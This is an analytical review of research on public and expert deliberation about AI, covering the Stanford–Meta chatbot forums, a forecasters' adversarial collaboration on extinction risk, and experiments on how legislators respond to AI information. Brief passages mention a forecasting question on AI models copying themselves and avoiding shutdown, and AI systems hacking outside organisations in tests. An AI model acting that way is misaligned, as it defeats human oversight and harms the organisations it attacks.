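
### The Stanford poll with Meta

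On the last weekend of October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a much larger poll with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. They asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people were in the control groups. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reported the results the following April.

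Participants in this poll took a five-question knowledge quiz. The largest gains were on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up. The share answering correctly rose from 40 to 60 per cent in Germany and from 34 to 50 per cent in the United States, but only from 25 to 33 per cent in Brazil. Chang and colleagues do not compare these scores with the control group's. Still, a 20-point rise in one weekend on a question covered by the briefing material is hard to attribute to the news.

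The control groups show how much opinions changed without the forum. German participants became more opposed to chatbots that seem as human as possible without telling the user, with average support falling by 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 10. But support in the German control group fell by 0.50 over the same period, so the forum's estimated effect was only 0.19 and not statistically significant. The table gives effects estimated this way, with asterisks marking the significant ones.

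| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| They should do so if the user knows and can delete the history | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| They should be as humanlike as possible even if the user doesn't know | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |

The first two rows are the best evidence from either poll on whether informing people persuades them to support the technology. Over the same weekend, participants became less willing to let chatbots use their conversations secretly and more willing to allow it if users were notified and had control. If discussion simply made people more favorable to the technology, support for both proposals should have risen.

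Most opinions did not change measurably. Of 144 comparisons (36 proposals in four countries), 30 showed a statistically significant change, and chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had eleven of the 30 and the United States had four.

The control groups, whose members only filled in two surveys, were also weaker than Norway's. About 39 per cent of people invited to the forum took part, while 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey, so the participants were probably keener on the subject. YouGov, the polling firm, recruited both participants and control groups from panels that people choose to join, whereas the Norwegians came from a national registry.

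In Germany, participants and the control group already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum, when about two would be expected by chance. Such gaps can create false effects, because groups that start unusually far apart tend to drift back together. Germany's largest estimated effect, 1.0 point, was on whether chatbots should take their information mainly from the user's national organisations. Participants started 0.7 points below the control group and rose by about half a point. The control group fell by about half a point despite having read and discussed nothing, so part of the estimated effect is probably drift.

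### What Meta's sponsorship means

The main finding was that participants became more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States and from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain, with increases of four or five points in Brazil and Germany. Chang and colleagues give no control-group figures for this question, so it is unknown how much the forum contributed to the change. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose from 60 to 71 per cent between the two surveys, and using a chatbot may have improved their opinion of AI more than discussing one did.

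The trade publication MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* took the results to suggest that the industry could benefit from advertising campaigns to teach consumers about the technology. That conclusion does not follow, because an advertisement, unlike the forum, does not present opposing arguments or let people question competing experts. The forum also made participants less tolerant of some things a company might want to do.

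Meta had more control over the questions than over the answers. Stanford directed the method, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing material and supplied many of the experts. But Meta chose the four countries, all of which have large numbers of its users, and the agenda consisted of choices about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should flirt or tell offensive jokes. None of the 36 proposals dealt with whether a regulator should inspect Meta's models, or what should happen if the company ignored the public's views.

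A company can run a fair poll on such an agenda without learning whether people want it to face outside checks. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forum as public feedback to complement what the company hears from experts and others. Such a forum is closer to careful market research than to oversight, though Meta did publish findings it might have found inconvenient.

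### Later polls

Stanford has since run many more Deliberative Polls and similar events on AI. In October 2024 it held another forum with Meta, this time on AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Participants discussed how far agents should personalise what they do and how far they should act without being asked, according to *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Taiwan's digital ministry published a report on a March 2024 deliberation about AI regulation with 468 participants. The 2025 events covered a wider range of subjects.

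| Date in 2025 | Country | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | United States | 410 | AI for teenagers |
| October | United States | 202, plus 52 from Colorado | The proposals in Colorado's AI law |
| November | India and United States | 503 | AI agents |
| November | India and United States | 600 | Frontier AI and AI wearables, such as smart glasses |
| December | Brazil | 226 | Governing and buying AI for public legal aid |

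The figures of 410, 600 and 226 count everyone who joined a discussion room. Researchers usually analyse answers from fewer people. For example, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported on 319 Americans for the discussion of wearables.

The Colorado poll is the closest successor to the Norwegian one, because the law covers algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. Participants also discussed the legal duties of companies that build and use such systems, a subject missing from Meta's 2023 agenda. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Because Colorado also had only 52 participants, its comparison could detect only large effects.

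Companies have become more involved. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere as partners in the November forum on agents. Alice Siu, the laboratory's associate director and an author of both the Norwegian and the Meta studies, said more would join the next round, planned for later in 2026. Having several sponsors makes it harder for one firm to shape the agenda around its own product, but it does not help with questions every sponsor would prefer to avoid, such as who should be liable when an agent spends a user's money by mistake.

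### From opinions to decisions

Neither the Norwegian poll nor the Meta forum tested whether anyone in power acted on the results. The Norwegian researchers had access to the right people, since at their closing conference in Bergen in June 2025 they shared a panel with speakers who presented the use of AI at NAV and the tax administration. But an official who already wanted to use AI could use a finding that informed citizens support it to justify a decision the poll had not changed. Comparing NAV's plans from before and after the results came out would help show whether the poll influenced its decisions or only justified them.

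Meta has promised to report periodically on how each forum affects its decisions. The most useful report would cover the finding on past conversations, because participants' views were clear and a change in the product would be easy to see. To attribute such a change to the forum, Meta would have to show that it had not already planned the change and that privacy law did not require it.

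## A long debate between people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger

The Norwegians who became more positive about AI after five hours of discussion had started, on average, close to neutral. People with settled and opposing views may be harder to persuade, even over a longer discussion. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 such people to argue for eight weeks about whether AI will destroy humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that by the end both sides could explain the other's reasons well, but their median forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 150.

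### The tournament of 2022

The institute had already tried this with a larger group. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a contest that rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

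Critics thought the contest was a poor test. Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before and had to absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. Another critic noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed the 2023 project partly to answer these complaints.

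### Eight weeks of argument

The institute chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For the worried group, it looked for people likely to put the chance above 10 per cent, and chose 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

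The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one call with an opponent, in which each tried to summarise the other's position. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

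The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching assigned reading of sceptical work for the worried group. The project was therefore a more thorough test of whether the case for worry would change sceptics' minds than of whether the sceptical case would change the minds of the worried group.

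Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

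After eight weeks, the least worried member of the worried group still gave a higher figure than the most worried sceptic.

Even the fall from 25 to 20 per cent may have had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and there was no control group to show how much worried people outside the project had changed their forecasts that spring. One participant did cite a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, which could have come from the debate. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

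Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations in their own fields report more change in belief than the forecasters showed. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had run studies together and could learn from the results, while the forecasters had only each other's arguments and the news.

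### How much a crux can settle

The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. A good crux has an uncertain answer that would change the forecast a lot. Many dramatic questions fail this test. In the study's public data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve gives a 15 per cent chance that a set of severe cyberattacks, most of them relying on AI, will happen by 2030. Eve puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent whether or not they happen, so the question is not a crux for Eve.

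Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. The most successful question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a worried participant called Yael.

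| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the pair's two estimates of the finding into one of 22.2 per cent, by averaging their odds. The gap they should expect once the answer is known is then

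0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The best crux therefore removes about one point of a 22.7-point disagreement, or roughly 5 per cent. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

If evaluators find the abilities, Yael and Blake will disagree more, because Yael's forecast will jump while Blake's will hardly move. They will come closer only if the years pass without such a finding and Yael becomes less worried. Yael does not expect that forecast to fall on average, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 equals the current 22.9. The gap is therefore expected to narrow only if we give some weight to Blake's view that the finding is unlikely.

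A consistent sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can expect at most a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1 per cent, because a greater chance would imply a higher forecast now. No single question was likely to close a gap this wide. Several surprises together might narrow it further, but participants did not forecast how they would react to such a combination.

### What both sides could agree on

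In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The worried group described the sceptical case much as the sceptics did, saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for the danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics likewise listed the worried group's concerns about fast progress and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

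A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out one important omission, the worried group's argument that survival also needs many things to go right. During the project, a participant called Teshi had explained that sceptics multiplied together the chances of each step towards disaster and got a small number, while worried participants did the same for each step towards safety and got a small number for survival. Someone who can list the worried group's concerns but misses this argument has not fully understood why the group's forecast of disaster is so high.

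The groups also agreed more about the long-run future than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important kinds of thinking, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. Both groups also saw a substantial risk that the next thousand years would bring extinction, the loss of half the population, or a steep fall in human well-being.

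| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Worried median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The medians in a column need not add up to 100, because they can come from different people.) The two groups differed mainly on timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought machines would take far longer to master physical work, and that some important tasks would still need people.

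This is a form of shared understanding, useful to anyone who had assumed that sceptics think AI will never amount to much. But Rosenberg and colleagues report no answers to these questions from before the debate, so the groups may have held these expectations all along and only discovered that they shared them.

### What kept them apart

The two groups trusted different people. The median worried participant would have cut their estimate of the risk from 25 to 6 per cent if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate. Sceptics would have learned most from a change of mind among superforecasters. Participants probably expected that people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only because of good new evidence, and did not mean that they would simply copy their peers.

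The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Sceptics distrusted long chains of theory and wanted examples of AI systems doing dangerous things. Worried participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to an unprecedented technology. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because history contains no examples. Another agreed, but replied that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. Both points are reasonable, but the second depends on skill at forecasting the next year or two carrying over to the next eighty, and there is little evidence that it does.

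Even extraordinary economic growth might not have settled the dispute. Participants considered what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. The worried group split six to five, because some took such growth as proof that people could control powerful AI and others took it as a sign of how powerful AI had become.

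### The forecasts against events

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent.

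The specialists were therefore less wrong about AI, but this does not show that they were right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. The more accurate forecasters did not hold systematically different views on long-term risks from the less accurate ones.

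Most of the 2023 cruxes have a 2030 deadline, but one has probably been settled already. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, from a list that included the Riemann hypothesis. The median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median worried participant 10 per cent. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 appears to meet the condition, though a panel has to decide. Neither group had expected the answer to change its estimate of the risk much. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12 per cent if AI succeeded and 0.10 per cent if it did not. The worried group's was slightly lower if AI succeeded than if it did not.

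The sceptics had said they would be persuaded by real demonstrations of danger rather than theory. In 2026, AI systems hacked outside organisations during tests, which comes closer to such a demonstration than anything the sceptics could have read in 2023. Hacking alone does not meet the terms of the METR question, though, which requires evaluators to find three other abilities. The institute could ask the same 22 people for new forecasts to find out whether events have changed their views more than argument did.

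### How far the result reaches

Twenty-two people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, cannot represent everyone with a view on AI. They wrote on a forum and talked by video, without the dinners and years of acquaintance that participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks valued. Most of the sceptics were practised forecasters, used to defending numerical estimates. People with less firm opinions might have changed their minds more, or been more easily swayed by a confident speaker.

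The answers about cruxes were also unstable. One question described two disasters caused by AI within three years, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. When worried participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if this happened was 37 per cent. When they spent about an hour, it was 17 per cent, lower than their forecast without any disaster. Worried participants had also tended to say that new AI policies would change their forecasts little, but several later lowered them because AI was getting attention from governments.

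Some researchers doubt that a single probability is the right measure. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, which other mathematical methods describe better. If so, part of the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent may reflect the different ways people turn ignorance into a number. Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, defends the use of numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that congressional hearings and workshops on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but that speakers rarely state the probability they are assuming.

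No officials took part, and the participants were asked to forecast, not to agree on rules. They might have found it easier to agree on rules, because several sceptics considered their own figures alarmingly high, and one thought that a 1 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. The gap also seems smaller for more immediate dangers. In an online exchange, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive says that superforecasters and specialists have so far been relatively aligned on the risks of AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks.

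## Whether policymakers respond to AI experts and to the public

A meeting such as the People's Panel or the Norwegian poll can inform its participants without influencing policymakers, so a few researchers have studied policymakers directly. They found that American state legislators respond to information, at least by clicking on a link or putting their names to a bill. There is less evidence that governments respond to what the public tells them about AI.

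### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021 an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States, inviting them to a webinar on AI policy that December. The emails were an experiment by two political scientists, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only a description of the think tank with a link to its website. They also varied whether the email presented AI as a matter of competition or of ethics, which made six versions. One ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match. A competition story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China.

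The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to more material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Offices were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party. These findings are useful to campaigners who assume that legislators will listen only to technical experts or to arguments about economic growth.

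These increases are relative, so the absolute change depends on how many offices engaged after the plain email. The table gives figures for three assumed rates, supposing that each kind of email went to a third of the offices, or about 2,430.

| Assumed engagement after the plain email | Offices engaged: plain email | Expert information | Story | Absolute increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 62 | 65 | 0.6 to 0.7 points |
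| 5% | 122 | 156 | 163 | 1.4 to 1.7 points |
| 10% | 243 | 311 | 326 | 2.8 to 3.4 points |

At a rate of 5 per cent, a story would have drawn responses from about 41 more offices than the plain email, and 93 per cent of the offices that received it would still have ignored it. The real rate was probably not as low as 2 per cent, because gaps of 13 to 16 offices between groups of this size could easily arise by chance. It is also unlikely to have been very high, because most state legislators are clearly not quick to answer emails about AI. When the same team emailed 7,355 of them a survey on AI that December, 129 offices (just under 2 per cent) answered, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff. More offices may have clicked on a link, since that takes less effort than filling in a survey.

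For a think tank, an extra 40 offices is a good result from rewriting an email. In an article for a wider audience, Schiff and Schiff wrote that stories "appear to help legislators get up to speed quickly", but the experiment measured whether offices wanted to know more and did not test what they learned. The person who clicked may also have been an assistant who never mentioned the email to the legislator.

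Offices in legislatures with long sessions and plenty of staff engaged much more than those in part-time legislatures, which probably needed the information more. States that had not yet legislated on AI also showed more interest, though this may not have lasted. Jacobson and her co-authors argue that AI bills often won support from both parties between 2019 and 2022 because neither party had yet claimed the issue and legislators deferred to academics and other experts they saw as neutral. Lobbying then became better organised and bills moved from studying AI to regulating it, so legislators who opened emails about facial recognition out of curiosity in 2021 might now check the sender first.

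### Briefings in one state legislature

Co-sponsoring a bill, which means publicly adding one's name to a colleague's proposal, is a bigger commitment than clicking on a link. *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer's (2018) dissertation, reports experiments that measured whether information led legislators to co-sponsor a bill. The experiments took place in an American state legislature that he does not name, and they had nothing to do with AI.

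Zelizer worked as an intern for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, an informal group of members interested in veterans' issues. For each of 76 legislators, he randomly picked four of 16 bills on veterans' affairs to explain in a private meeting. He brought a short written report on each bill, covering the current law, the problem and the cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up a student's scholarship. He told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

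All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting, a far better response than a mass email is likely to get. They co-sponsored the bills explained to them in 41 of 304 cases (13.5 per cent), compared with 74 of 912 cases (8.1 per cent) for the bills that were not explained. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 10 points. Zelizer describes the effect as a 60 per cent increase, which amounts to about 16 extra co-sponsorships from the 76 meetings.

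Conditions suited a briefing because the information Zelizer supplied was scarce. The legislators worked part-time with few staff, the lower chamber had no committee on veterans, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups. An expert who briefs legislators on AI competes with companies, trade associations and campaigners who offer their own briefings, so one more might have less effect.

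Information could also reduce support. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out in his briefings. Among legislators he had not briefed on the bill, 78 per cent co-sponsored it and 93 per cent voted for it. Both figures were about 16 points lower among those he had briefed. The result is only suggestive, because he singled out this one bill afterwards, but it is encouraging that legislators can be put off by a flaw. However, the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so the briefed legislators seem to have remained wary of a fault that was no longer there. AI changes quickly, so a briefing on it could easily go out of date while the people who heard it still rely on it.

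The briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, the published version of the study, Zelizer (2018) warns that better information is "not a free lunch", because it widened the gap between likely supporters and everyone else. Organisers therefore may not be able to rely on a shared set of facts to bring opponents together.

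Legislators also passed on what they had learned, or at least copied one another. Zelizer combined this experiment with a repeat the following year and found that sharing an office with a briefed colleague had nearly 80 per cent as much effect as being briefed. This happened only with bills that reached a vote, which suggests that members asked for advice when they needed it. A meeting that few legislators attend, like the later sessions of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, could therefore also influence legislators who weren't there. But nobody in Zelizer's study shared an office with a member of the other party, so the advice may have spread only within parties.

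### Discussion across party lines

Zelizer's remaining experiment is closer to the meetings that think tanks hold, because legislators talked in a group. Members of a caucus for first-term legislators from both parties each proposed a few of their own bills for discussion. Zelizer randomly selected one bill per member and did not reveal the selections until the meeting had begun. Nine of the 16 members attended, which left nine selected bills to compare with 16 unselected ones.

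The presenters mostly explained what their bills would do and why they cared about them. One, whose brother-in-law had died of an opioid overdose, wanted first responders to carry the antidote. Members asked about costs and existing law, and presenters largely avoided talking about party or ideology.

| Outcome | Bills not selected | Estimated effect of selection | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
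| Legislators of the other party who co-sponsored | 3.9% | +4.4 points | −0.5 to +9.3 |
| Legislators of the sponsor's party who co-sponsored | 9.6% | 0.0 points | −9.8 to +9.8 |
| Amendments adopted per bill | 0.19 | −0.11 | −0.44 to +0.22 |
| Bills passed | 29% | −5 points | −40 to +30 |

Support from the other party roughly doubled. Zelizer counts this as statistically significant because he tested only for an increase. The result falls just short of significance under the usual test, which allows for a change in either direction. Zelizer suggests that legislators hear so little about the other party's bills that they learn a lot from a short conversation. If he is right, mixed meetings have an advantage over briefings, which mostly swayed legislators who were already sympathetic. But members had chosen bills they thought suitable for a mixed audience and left out the most partisan ones,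 so a bill to license AI developers might gain less support.

The discussions had no detectable effect on whether bills passed or how they changed, but with only 25 bills, the experiment could have missed even a very large effect. Raising the pass rate from 29 per cent by 10 percentage points would be a great success for any seminar, but a researcher would need about 350 bills in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. State legislatures introduced only about 150 bills on AI between 2019 and 2022, according to Jacobson and her colleagues, too few for such a test.

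Zelizer also describes a bill that shows early support may not last. A Democrat told the caucus about a proposal to require car booster seats for children up to age twelve, and a Republican at the meeting co-sponsored it. The bill passed the state senate unanimously and the house with two-thirds in favour. While it awaited the governor's signature, conservative activists attacked it as government interference in parenting. The legislature recalled the bill and killed it, with two-thirds of the house now opposed, and the Republican withdrew his name. The legislators at the meeting had discussed the policy but had not foreseen who would object.

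The activists' success fits a wider pattern. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University, reports that state legislators' priorities follow those of politically engaged partisans in their states more closely than those of other constituents. A mini-public has to compete with these partisans for legislators' attention, and most of its members have never posed a threat to a legislator's re-election.

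### Whether Congress follows public interest in AI

Experiments like these test how legislators respond when somebody sends them information. Daniel Schiff, one of the two researchers behind the email study, has also examined whether members of Congress posted more about AI when the public did. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected about 4.9 million public Twitter posts that used the hashtag "#AI" between 2017 and 2019, along with posts about AI by members of Congress and articles in The New York Times.

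Congress responded slightly to public posts about AI. When public posting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied, Congress posted about 1.5 more messages on AI that week. This was a 22 per cent increase on the average of 6.7 a week for the whole of Congress, but only one or two extra tweets among 535 voting members. A rise in posts by Congress was associated with an increase of only about 2 per cent in public posting. Schiff used another model to check whether public posts predicted what Congress did in later weeks, and again found that the public led.

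Congress and the public could both have been reacting to something else. A new product or a scandal might prompt ordinary users to post within hours and congressional offices to follow a few days later, even if no one in Congress had read the users' posts. For this reason, Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of cause and effect. People who use the hashtag "#AI" are also an unusual sample of the public, and probably include many more software developers and investors than a citizens' panel would.

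Schiff concludes that the public led Congress only when it talked about AI in general or about innovation and the economy, and not when it talked about ethics. The evidence for this is weaker than his wording suggests. A typical rise in public posts about innovation went with 0.46 more posts by Congress on that subject, compared with 0.26 for ethics. Only the innovation result was statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Schiff allows that the public may have influenced Congress somewhat on ethics too. There is stronger evidence that Congress's interest in AI ethics grew without much help from the public. Over three years, ethics went from almost none of Congress's posts about AI to about half, while its share of public posts rose only from about 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent.

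Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* found that broad statements about ethics in American AI policy often did not lead to specific proposals, and that experts still dominated the proposals despite widespread calls for public participation. A better-informed public would not remove any of the obstacles Schiff suggests: some ethical aims may be technically hard to meet or politically unacceptable, and agencies may lack the powers they would need.

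### What three governments did with public comments

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares public consultations on AI by the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia. The American consultation covered open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that make the models work so that anyone can run them. Colombia asked for comments on a draft plan for ethical and sustainable AI, and Australia asked how to support responsible AI.

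| Country | Open for comment | Written comments | Largest group of respondents | Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 weeks in 2024 | 326 | Individuals (74%) | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it |
| Colombia | 9 days in 2024 | 73 | Academics (58%) | A final plan six days later, with the draft's structure and content |
| Australia | 9 weeks in 2023 | 510 | Individuals (36% of published comments) | An interim report linking concerns to planned measures |

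None of the governments made it easy for a newcomer to take part. The American notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia's science ministry did not attach the draft plan to its call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia did more, holding roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. Its consultation coincided with the official report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government unlawfully used an automated system to pursue welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged people to respond.

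The researchers conclude that all three governments informed and consulted the public and acknowledged its comments, but that none was "responsive", because none really changed its policy. The case against Colombia is the most convincing, since readers can compare the draft plan with the final version. The ministry told the researchers that it had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. Six days is not long for that, even with only 73 responses, and the final plan did not mark any changes.

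The verdict seems harsh on Australia. Aaronson and Moreno themselves say that the government set up a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards in response to public comments, and that it committed to exploring a permanent one. That is a response, although it gave a role to experts rather than to the people who had commented. The government might have set up the group anyway, since advisory bodies are a common way to begin regulating a new technology. A researcher could check whether ministers had planned it before the consultation opened.

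Most people who sent comments could not find out whether anyone had used them, and civil society groups had the same complaint about the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This is a more serious failure than the low turnout that Aaronson and Moreno stress. Less than 1 per cent of each population took part, but even a million comments from volunteers would not be a representative sample.

### From a signature to a working rule

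A click does not by itself change how anyone oversees AI. A legislator or an assistant still has to read the material, decide that it matters and back a bill. The bill then has to get through committee and both chambers and be signed, and an agency has to enforce it. In Zelizer's briefing experiment, only six of the 16 bills reached a vote in the lower chamber. The other ten usually failed to do so because of their cost, not because anyone disliked them, so persuading more legislators to co-sponsor them would not have changed the law. Tweets are even further from changing oversight, since members of Congress can post about AI every day without supporting any bill.

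Information is also only one factor in whether laws pass. California's SB 813 became much easier to pass after its author gave up the liability shield, and no experiment on briefings would have captured that bargain. Legislators may understand a proposal and still oppose it because of who would pay for it. Such opposition is probably a bigger obstacle for AI than for veterans' scholarships, because rules on AI developers impose costs on some of the world's richest companies.

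Researchers could still measure policymakers' decisions more directly than they have so far. A think tank could combine the two designs by choosing a real AI bill in each of several states, offering a briefing to randomly selected legislators, and recording which legislators co-sponsor the bill, propose amendments or vote for it. The legislators should include some who are unlikely to agree with the think tank, since Zelizer's results suggest that a briefing is least likely to persuade them.

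The same method would suit training courses for legislative staff, such as Stanford University's congressional boot camp on AI. Staff do much of the drafting, so teaching them could matter more than emailing the legislators they work for. If a course had more applicants than places, its organisers could choose participants by lottery, then compare the bills and amendments later produced by the offices of those admitted and those turned away. Unless the effect was large, they would probably need to combine several years of applicants to detect it.

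They should also publish who pays for the course and what it teaches. A single meeting with an intern influenced which bills legislators supported, and a course lasting several days gives its teachers and funders a much better chance to influence which rules for AI companies staff consider sensible.
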